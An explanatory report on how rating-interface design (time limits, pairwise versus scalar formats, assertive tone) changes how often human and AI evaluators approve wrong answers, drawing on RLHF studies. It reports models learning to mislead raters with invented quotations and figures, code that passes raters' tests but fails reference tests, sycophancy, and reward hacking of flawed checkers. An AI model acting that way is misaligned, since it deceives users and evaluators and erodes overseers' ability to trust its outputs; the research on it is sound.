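# How the design of rating interfaces changes how often evaluators are fooled

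## What is a rating interface, and when has a rater been fooled?

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what those systems write. A rater (also called a labeler, annotator or evaluator) reads an answer and records a verdict, which developers use to train the model or measure its quality. The rating interface consists of the question put to the rater, the response scale, the material on the screen and its order, and the time allowed. A rater has been fooled when they approve an answer that is convincing but wrong. How often this happens depends partly on the interface.

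Developers choose these screens largely by habit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method that relies most on ratings, Lambert (2025) calls the interface "more of an art than a science" and adds that researchers have not thoroughly studied the effect of subtle changes.

### One rating from start to finish

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters a long article, a question about it and two possible answers. One article was about women in politics, and the question was what its author saw as a drawback of emotion's current role in politics. Option A was that it lets people, especially men, avoid confronting their anxieties. Option B was that it fosters low confidence and a negative view of the world. A language model had picked A and written a paragraph defending its choice.

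The rater saw all of this at once and had three minutes. Five buttons ranged from "The answer is A (100% confidence)" through "I'm not sure" to full confidence in B, and a box asked for a reason. The researchers counted any confidence above 50% in the model's choice as approval and everything else, including "I'm not sure", as disapproval. They would have recorded more approvals from the same clicks if they had counted "I'm not sure" as approval. They compared each verdict with a gold label, the reference verdict on whether the answer is right. For these questions, three to five people who had read the article without a time limit provided the gold label.

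In an evaluation, developers add up the raters' approvals and report a score, whereas in training they use the verdicts to change the model. Lambert outlines three steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. The reward model replaces the raters at this step because paying people to read every practice answer would cost too much. RLHF is now one of several stages of training, alongside methods that use automatic checkers, and AI judges (language models that rate answers) have taken over some of the rating.

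Converting ratings into training data discards much of what the rater expressed. Some early RLHF projects offered raters eight steps between "A is much better" and "B is much better", then reduced each choice to a win or loss before training the reward model. A common form of reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and treats the chance that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 as 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If raters choose a fluent wrong answer over a plain correct one in 70% of comparisons, the best fit scores the wrong answer about 0.85 higher.

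Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, what the rater says about it, and what the reward model predicts. The developer wants correct answers but trains on the reward model's predictions. In their experiment, the reward models were trained on other people's ratings, including 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors pick the better of two answers. Training against these models made raters approve answers more often, but the answers became barely more correct. When the researchers trained on the gold labels instead, false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the problem came more from flaws in the reward than from reinforcement learning itself.

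### Why an approved wrong answer matters more than a random slip

Raters also make mistakes because they get tired or click the wrong button. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption that disagreement among raters is noise around a stable preference, and that enough labels will average it out. This is roughly sound for truly random mistakes, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) show in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of automatic reward checkers. If a checker approves wrong answers at rate p and rejects right ones at rate q, regardless of what the answers look like, then a right answer earns 1 − q on average and a wrong one earns p, a gap of 1 − p − q. With both rates at 20%, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, which slows learning but doesn't change its direction.

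Errors that follow a pattern differ from random ones because the model can learn the pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with automatic checkers rather than human raters. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted faults in the checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic wrongful rejections had the same effect, even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English (one of the models switched to Chinese). Systematic false approvals did lasting damage. When the checker approved anything containing the word "Certainly", the model stopped improving at 64% correct, compared with 86% with a sound checker. When the checker approved anything containing "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number at the end, and its score fell below 1%.

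Once a trick earns full reward every time, also being right adds no reward, and if the trick interferes with right answers, training eliminates them. A checker's starting error rate doesn't reliably predict how much damage it will do. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value started with fewer false approvals than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm.

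Random error can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that collapsed when 30% of its rewards were randomly flipped. They also report that the models in the arithmetic experiment did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Human raters are surely less consistent than a planted keyword, which could make their errors harder to exploit, but training a reward model on their choices removes that protection. If raters prefer the fluent wrong answer in seven comparisons out of ten, the resulting reward model scores it higher every time.

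Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced this process for one bias, a preference for answers that agree with the user. They took questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the top-scoring answer out of many then increased agreement with the mistake on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

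Raters on a project usually all see the same interface. If its design makes a certain kind of wrong answer look right, raters will tend to make the same error, and hiring more of them will not cancel it out.

### The choices on the screen

Experiments have varied the following features of the interface. The examples are simplified.

| Interface choice | What the rater might meet |
|---|---|
| Comparing or scoring | A request to pick the better of two answers (pairwise comparison), or to give one answer a mark from 1 to 7 (scalar rating) |
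| Time and order | A three-minute limit, or a first verdict that the rater must record before any AI help appears |
| The model's confidence | A line under the answer: "65% confident" |
| Citations | A link to a web page after each claim |
| Help from an AI assistant | Quotations from search results, a chain of reasoning, or the bare verdict "inaccurate" |
| An AI-written critique | A note from a second model: "this program fails on an empty list" |
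| The case for both answers | Two texts side by side, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" |

### Measuring whether raters were fooled

The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right. Many papers call it the false positive rate. If 30 answers are wrong and raters approve 15 of them, the rate is 50%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the gold label, so it doesn't distinguish between approving a wrong answer and rejecting a right one.

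Two further measures apply only when the interface includes AI help. Over-reliance means following the help when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. Under-reliance means disregarding the help when it is right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, measures over-reliance by comparing raters who saw the assistant's output with raters who worked alone, in cases where the assistant was wrong. It measures under-reliance by how often raters were still wrong when the assistant was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, counting over-reliance only when a person starts with the right judgement, receives wrong advice and switches. This definition requires a record of the first judgement and excludes every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

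Over-reliance and false approval overlap but are not the same. An AI assistant can mistakenly rate a wrong answer as right or a right answer as wrong, and only the first mistake leads to false approvals. A rater can also approve a wrong answer without AI help, or despite a correct warning.

None of these measures by itself separates a rater who sees the difference between right and wrong answers from one who is merely strict. For that, researchers borrow from signal detection theory. Picture each answer as leaving the rater with an impression of how right it looks. The impressions from right answers form a bell curve, and those from wrong answers form a second bell curve lower down, overlapping the first. The rater draws a line somewhere and approves whatever falls above it. Leniency is the position of that line. Discrimination is the distance between the curves, and its measure is d′ ("d-prime"):

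d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

The function z turns a share into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. A share of 50% gives 0 because the line runs through the middle of the curve. A share of 84% gives about +1 because the line is one standard deviation below the middle, and 16% gives about −1. Each z locates the rater's line relative to one of the curves, so subtracting one z from the other cancels the line's position and leaves the gap between the curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the two kinds of item as indistinguishable when d′ is zero. The formula assumes that the two curves have the same width, which may not be true of real ratings, so small differences in d′ deserve little weight.

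The criterion c measures the position of the line and equals minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. When approval counts as the positive response, a lower c means a more lenient rater.

Now take 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and three invented interfaces.

| Interface | Right answers approved (of 70) | Wrong answers approved (of 30) | Accuracy | False approval rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
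| A | 60 | 15 | 75% | 50% | 1.07 | −0.53 |
| B | 66 | 21 | 75% | 70% | 1.05 | −1.05 |
| C | 63 | 9 | 84% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

Raters using interfaces A and B are equally accurate, because B's raters approve six more right answers but also six more wrong ones. The nearly equal d′ confirms that B's raters distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well as A's but are more lenient. They approve 70% of wrong answers, compared with 50% for A, so a developer who trains on the approvals rewards 21 wrong answers instead of 15. Raters using interface C approve more right answers than A's raters and fewer wrong ones, which a change in leniency alone could not produce.

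Raters using A could also lower their false approval rate to 30% just by being stricter. But if A's d′ stayed the same, they would approve only about 49 of the 70 right answers, and their accuracy would drop to about 70%, the same as if they approved every answer. A lower false approval rate is therefore an improvement only if raters keep approving right answers at about the same rate.

An experiment with 290 people closely parallels the contrast between A and B. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some explored the evidence with AI help but without a recommendation, and some had no help. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who saw a recommendation needed less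 evidence before they said yes, and this shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who knew the task better tended to have higher d′, but their knowledge did not protect them against the shift. Word puzzles differ from rating AI answers, but the experiment shows that measuring only accuracy can miss this kind of shift.

An interface can also make evaluators reject more correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI judges, not people, on recommendations that came with longer or shorter accounts of how a model had reached them. The judges caught nearly every planted error whichever account they saw. With the more detailed accounts, wrongful rejections increased, from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible judge.

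Many studies of AI help report only overall accuracy, agreement or trust, none of which shows how often raters were fooled. Raters can agree perfectly while all approving the same wrong answers, and agreement with the AI rises whenever they accept its answer, right or wrong. Trust is an attitude, whereas Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is something people do, sometimes just to save time. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) narrowed 729 search results to 22 papers, using criteria that included an objective measure of whether people relied on AI at the right moments. Peer review and other filters account for part of that drop, but they excluded several studies for measuring only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. If a paper reports accuracy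 on wrong answers separately and raters could only approve or reject, the false approval rate is 100% minus that accuracy.

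## How often do raters approve wrong answers when the interface gives no help?

In the experiments that measured false approvals directly, people without AI help approved between 30% and 70% of the wrong answers they judged. The rate depended on the task, what the raters knew, and which model had written the answers. This rate is the baseline for new designs, because researchers who add something to a rater's screen usually compare it with a screen that offers no help.

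The fullest measurements come from Wen and colleagues. To test whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch, they showed raters answers from the same model before and after training. Because the interface stayed the same throughout, the results don't show whether a different one would have done better, but they do give a baseline for a fairly typical interface.

### Readers with three minutes, programmers with ten

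For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. The passages came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is a lot to read in three minutes.

In a second task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged Python programs written for problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. Each student had 10 minutes per program and could write test cases and run the program on them. A program counted as right only if it passed every reference test for its problem, an average of 34 tests per problem.

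To screen these people, the researchers first hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, gave each ten practice items, and dismissed readers who blindly agreed with the model and programmers who cheated or wrote malformed tests. They also paid more for accuracy. A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and a programmer earned from $1 for a confident mistake to $9 for a confident correct verdict. People chosen less carefully would probably have done worse.

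Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters. The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs, one using the general reward model built on Chatbot Arena comparisons and the other using a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for them. Raters in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest reference tests. This substitute reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

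| Task and training reward | False approval rate, before and after RLHF | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three set-ups, while accuracy barely improved. To make the false approval rates comparable, the researchers calculated each one only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This is probably why the same untrained reading model has two different starting false approval rates.

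In the reading task, raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their overall error rate rose by 7 points in one run and 16 in the other, and with the task-specific reward model they did worse than chance. Greater leniency alone would have raised the error rate only slightly. About half the answers were right, so more lenient raters would also have approved more right answers, offsetting most of the extra false approvals.

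Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading runs and for 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible raters do not explain the result. The raters also kept trying. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Readers approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence, whereas the programmers' extra mistakes came mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how hard the problems were.

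### What the raters fell for

Wen and colleagues read the raters' comments to find out what had persuaded them. One question was about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals. The untrained model's argument for the wrong option consisted of vague remarks about publishers' income. The trained model's argument for the same option used invented quotations with many figures, including a claimed gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy, and the rater cited these figures as a reason to agree.

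Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the untrained model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and raters found it less convincing. The untrained model also contradicted itself, for instance by arguing for option A and then choosing B. After training, its arguments were consistent and their logical flaws were subtler. The trained model sometimes quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, so raters could not catch these errors just by checking that the quotation existed.

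The trained programming model produced wrong programs that passed the raters' own tests. On one problem, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the reference tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the reference tests but failed the rater's first test, and it was neatly divided into functions, so the rater could see where the mistake was. After training, wrong programs had fewer functions and more tangled logic, which made raters more dependent on testing. These programs also had fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

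Apart from the measurements of program structure, this account is based on selected cases. These cases show what fooled some raters, but not how often each trick worked.

### Did ordinary RLHF cause the rise?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined this experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the software had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check the shortened stories, and in 86–88% of cases it classified the story as lacking the information needed to answer the questions.

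The reward models received the question, the two options and the answering model's argument, but not the story. The answering model could therefore seldom work out which option was right, and the reward model could not recognise a right answer. The answering model could learn little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

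They then repaired the set-up for the general reward model by switching to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in a whole story, giving the full text to both the answering model and the reward model, and having the answering model reason before it chose. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. In a further run, they kept the newer model but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as accuracy falling while the reward rises.

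That last run weakens both sides' case. If a newer model and some smaller changes were enough to stop the fall in accuracy, the original result was fragile, and the missing text cannot have been the whole cause, although Chandna and colleagues say in their summary that it was. But the reward still rose with hardly any gain in accuracy, which is much the same pattern that worried Wen and colleagues. The critics did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have been fooled by the new wrong answers, which made up 28% of the total even in the fully repaired run.

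The critics did not rerun the other two set-ups either, but they found that training had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have led the model to write the dense code that raters found hard to read.

Wen and colleagues defended both choices as realistic. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. They still regard the misleading answers as an unintended result of training. The second defense is somewhat reasonable, since hurried raters do judge partly by how an argument sounds. But the raters in the experiment could at least search the article on their screens, and a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide most of the story from the answering model. Readers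 of the paper could not easily have noticed the problem, because an appendix table of training inputs omits the story at every stage, even the stages where the answering model received the story's opening.

The measured approval rates are still valid despite this criticism, because the raters had the complete stories and the gold labels did not depend on how anyone had trained the model. With this interface and these time limits, screened and paid readers approved 65–70% of the trained model's wrong answers on the questions compared. It is still unclear whether RLHF with complete inputs would have produced such answers. False approvals rose less when the researchers rewarded correctness, but this does not settle the question. The model in that run never learned to explain itself well, so unconvinced readers chose "I'm not sure", which counted as disapproval. Chandna and colleagues accept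 that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

### Baselines with newer models

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) provide a more recent baseline in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. One group of 25 saw only the problem and the final answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

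Participants approved 54.2% of the wrong answers and 60.4% of the right ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.16, so they could barely tell the two apart. The 54.2% figure comes from only about a hundred verdicts, so the real rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The researchers deliberately picked problems that most participants could not solve. When participants said they knew the answer at once, 80% of their verdicts were correct, compared with about 47% on the other problems.

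Raters who can do the work themselves are much harder to fool. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the mathematical and reading skills of 19 undergraduates, then had them judge a model's answers to contest mathematics problems. When the students saw only the answer, they judged it correctly 83.6% of the time. The researchers do not report separately how often people approved wrong answers, but half of the answers in the study were wrong, so that rate is very unlikely to have been above a third.

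The same researchers used AI judges to study whether training makes errors harder to catch. They took two small open models at successive stages of training and showed the judges each answer first alone, then with the model's reasoning. In one test on grade-school mathematics, seeing the reasoning led the judges to catch 71.7% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted. After the model was trained on pairwise preferences, that share fell to 60.2%.

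This is only weak evidence that preference training makes wrong answers more persuasive. The change was small or absent on several other tests. The model's accuracy also rose from 66% to 82% during the same stage, so the remaining errors came from harder questions. Wen and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing answers to the same questions.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar tendency when they compared weaker and stronger models. On general-knowledge questions, AI judges that had first accepted a wrong answer changed their verdict after reading the reasoning in 32% of cases when the answer came from the small model Tulu 3.1, but in only 5% when it came from the much more accurate DeepSeek-V3. There were exceptions, such as contest mathematics, where the AI judges caught about four in five of the errors made by Llama 4 Maverick, a large and accurate model. These figures may not apply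 to people, but they give little reason to expect that better models will be easier to check.

### Assertive, long and flattering answers

An answer's tone can mislead raters even when nobody has trained the model to persuade them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this by asking five models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Before the request, they put a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and uncertain, to use complex language, or to use simple language. A baseline version had no hidden instruction.

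Paid online workers then marked the errors in each answer. A change of tone might also change how many errors a model makes, so the researchers labelled 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table gives the results for factual errors. The last column shows the share of errors the workers missed. It is calculated from the other two columns on the assumption that every error the workers reported was real, so the true share could be higher.

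| Style of the answer | Answers in which workers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one | Share of faulty answers the workers missed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

Workers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, which actually contained the most. The numbers are rough because 300 labels spread over five styles leave about 60 answers per style, of which perhaps 6 to 15 were faulty. The researchers also concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers differed in content too, since they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Even so, the gap between styles is large and in the direction the researchers had predicted.

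The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay suggests that few did so thoroughly. Workers received 60 pence for marking errors in a pair of answers, and the median wage was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Complex language did not have the same effect. Workers reported factual errors slightly less often in complex answers than in simple ones (4.4% against 5.1%), but the researchers also found fewer errors in the complex answers (18.6% against 25.0%).

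Developers more often collect an overall score than a list of errors, and assertiveness is related to those scores too. Separate groups of workers rated the quality and assertiveness of answers, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between quality and complexity was 0.53. These correlations don't establish whether workers liked answers because they sounded assertive or thought answers sounded assertive because they were good. Among answers of equal rated quality, those from Llama 2 13B, the only model in the group with full RLHF training, sounded more assertive than the others. Because the models also differed in other ways, Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality.

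Factual errors, by contrast, had little influence on the overall score. In an earlier part of the study, one group of workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 answers and another group scored the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. Workers may have overlooked factual errors rather than not caring about truth, since they agreed with one another less about these errors than about any other kind.

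Asking about accuracy separately only partly solves the problem. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. Workers marked these answers as factually wrong more often, even though an irrelevant answer is no less likely to be true. Apparently, a bad overall impression affected their judgement of accuracy, and a good impression could presumably make workers miss errors in the same way. The order of the questions also had an effect. When workers had to mark errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed the errors more closely, though some of that may be people staying consistent with the errors they had just marked.

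The evidence that length affects ratings is weaker because the researchers did not vary it on purpose. Workers gave longer answers higher scores, up to the point where the answers became repetitive. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study by Kabir and colleagues of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People in that study preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of tone.

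Flattery works differently because it depends on what the person already believes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. In a direct test, a user stated a common misconception, and independent raters chose between a well-written answer that agreed with it and a truthful one that corrected it. The raters sometimes chose the false answer. According to a summary of the paper, they found it harder to tell the two apart as the misconceptions became more difficult. These raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the false answers persuaded them without flattering them personally.

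A later check suggests that raters do prefer agreement, but not consistently. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers three collections of human preferences, including Chatbot Arena, and takes into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Rewarding agreement leads to false approvals only when the user is wrong, which the rater has to know already or find out.

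## Does comparing two answers fool raters more often than scoring one?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures how often people approve wrong answers under both formats, and the indirect evidence is mixed. People usually rank ordinary items correctly more often when they compare them than when they score them. AI judges also do better when they compare ordinary answers, but comparing misleads them more than scoring does when the worse answer has more surface appeal.

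The rating format matters because training now relies heavily on comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) point out in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* that most recent projects train their reward models only on two-way choices, partly because developers assume that choices are more reliable than scores.

### How scores and choices become training signals

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, trained one kind of reward model on scores and another on choices. For the scores, they rescaled each mark from 1–7 to a target a between 0 and 1, then trained the model to make this quantity small:

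(σ(f) − a)²

Here f is the reward the model gives the answer, and σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^−f) maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This is ordinary regression, so a mark of 7 raises an answer's reward and a mark of 1 lowers it, regardless of the other answers to the same question.

For the choices, they made this quantity small:

−log σ(g₁ − g₂)

Here g₁ is the reward of the answer the rater chose and g₂ is the reward of the answer they rejected. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which σ(g₁ − g₂) is the probability of the rater's choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 0.13 when the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2.

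The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so it stays the same if both rewards drop by 10. A choice therefore shows which answer the rater preferred, but not whether either answer is good.

### When both answers are wrong

Suppose the question is how many moons Mars has. The right number is two. Answer A is "Mars has three moons, as orbital surveys have confirmed", and answer B is "One, I think". The table shows what a rater who knows the right number can record.

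| Format | What the rater records | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 7 | 1 for A, 1 for B | Both answers deserve a low reward |
| Forced choice | A or B wins | The winner deserves a higher reward than the loser |
| Choice with a tie option | Tie | Usually nothing |
| Choice with a "both wrong" option | Both wrong | Nothing, unless the developer uses this record separately |

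When raters must choose between two answers, even a rater who isn't fooled by either one has to pick a winner. If both answers are equally wrong, the rater will probably pick the one that sounds better, so the reward model learns to favor style. Scoring lets a knowledgeable rater reject both answers, though a rater who believes a wrong answer may still give it a high score.

Pairs in which both answers are wrong become common when questions are hard. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and its two answers to a question are right or wrong independently, both are wrong in 9% of pairs. If it answers only 30% correctly, both are wrong in 49%. The real shares are probably higher, because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

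A tie option spares raters from picking a meaningless winner, but it doesn't distinguish two wrong answers from two right ones. The usual loss also can't use ties, so Bansal and colleagues discarded every pair that raters had marked as equal. The Davidson model, a variant of the Bradley–Terry model, can use ties by giving them their own probability. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used it in a study of Chinese paintings, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They still needed scores to fix the overall level, so they used paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on as reference points for the rest.

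The same approach could work for AI answers if raters scored a small set and compared the rest. A developer could also treat each "both wrong" verdict as two low scores. Either method would restore the information that a simple choice between two answers leaves out.

Raters do use a tie option, but some use it more than others. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the raters' combined verdict was "equal" for 31% of pairs. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three experts judging 30 hard-to-separate pairs chose the neutral option more readily than online workers, who tended to avoid it. If less expert raters avoid the neutral option, adding one will not stop them from picking some winners arbitrarily.

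### People usually order items better by comparing them

Raw accuracy figures make comparing look better than it is, because comparing two answers is an easier task than judging one, even when the rater perceives the answers equally well. Suppose a rater picks whichever of two answers gives the stronger impression of being right. Under the bell curves that define d′, the gap between the two impressions averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so the rater picks the right answer with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of the function z. A rater who judges single answers, half of them right, and leans neither way is correct with probability Φ(d′/2). When d′ is 1, the rater is correct 76% of the time when comparing and 69% of the time when judging single answers.

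To compare the two methods more fairly, researchers turn scores into choices by treating the higher-scored item as the winner. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments that did this, five of which had known right answers. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of 100 online workers either to estimate a number for every item or to say which of two items had the larger number. They counted a tied score as half an error.

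| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s, 181 s |
| Number of misspelled words in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s, 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s, 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s, 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s, 134 s |

Comparing led to fewer errors than scoring in all five tasks and took less time. The biggest gain was for distances, where many people can tell which of two journeys is longer without knowing either length. The spelling task is the closest to rating AI answers because workers had to find mistakes in text. Comparing reduced errors by only 6 points in that task, and neither format was much better than guessing, which would produce 50% errors.

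Each comparison also yields less information than a score. Shah and colleagues showed mathematically that comparisons give better final estimates only if their error rate is low enough to make up for the lost information. They recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with practising attorneys in *JudgmentBench*. For each of 30 legal tasks, they prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels of quality. The attorneys compared documents in pairs and also scored them against a rubric, a list of criteria that adds points for required elements and subtracts points for faults such as invented material. The comparisons favoured the better document 66.9% of the time, while the rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Rubric scoring also took more than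 twice as long.

The gap is striking, but the attorneys scored with a rubric rather than a simple 1–7 scale. A rubric directs attention to points its author thought of in advance, so raters with a plain scale might have done better. The quality levels also came from prompts rather than planted errors, so a weaker document could be thin or badly organised without being wrong. The experiment therefore shows that comparing helped experts recognise better work, but not necessarily that it helped them catch false statements.

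Similarly, in a small study of image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people's comparisons matched the reference ratings more often than their direct scores did.

Other studies measured only whether raters agreed with one another. A common measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Gienapp and colleagues had 420 online workers compare answers that people and GPT-4o had written from search results. After the researchers removed the least reliable workers, alpha averaged 0.41, compared with 0.21 in a smaller trial in which workers scored single answers. However, the researchers did not ask workers to judge factual correctness, because that would have required checking each answer against its sources. Zhao and colleagues also found higher agreement when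 art experts compared paintings than when the same experts scored them, but judgments of paintings have no right answer.

One agreement study, *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021), did cover factual errors. Workers judged whether news summaries were faithful to their articles, some by scoring each summary and others by picking the most and least faithful from a set. Agreement (alpha) was 0.16 for picking and 0.04 for scoring on one collection of articles, and 0.25 and 0.22 on the other. Picking was more consistent, though only slightly on the second collection, and all four figures are low.

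Comparing can also tire raters. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues gave participants eight texts. Those who scored the texts took 26 minutes on average, while those who compared all 28 possible pairs took 61. Three of the five people interviewed about comparing called it tedious or exhausting, and some participants skimmed. Few people were interviewed, and a project can avoid the problem by showing each answer only once or twice. But raters who skim are more likely to miss subtle errors, so the speed advantage of comparing in simpler tasks may not hold for long answers.

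### How often do scores and choices disagree?

Bansal and colleagues collected scores and choices for the same 500 pairs of answers and found that the two formats often led to different verdicts. Online workers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better answer in each pair or marked the two as equal. When the researchers turned the scores into choices, 59.4% of the results differed from the workers' actual choices. (GPT-3.5, acting as an AI judge, had a mismatch of 58%. The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.)

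Only 14.2% of the pairs were reversals, in which one answer scored higher but the other won the comparison. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The researchers used 13 workers for each format, so some of the mismatch probably reflects ordinary disagreement between people.

The researchers compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving full credit for a match and half credit when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, agreement between scores and choices is about 63%. Changing the format therefore altered the verdict about as much as changing the worker did. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second comes from comparing two combined verdicts, which should be steadier than a single worker's. So the format may have had some effect of its own.

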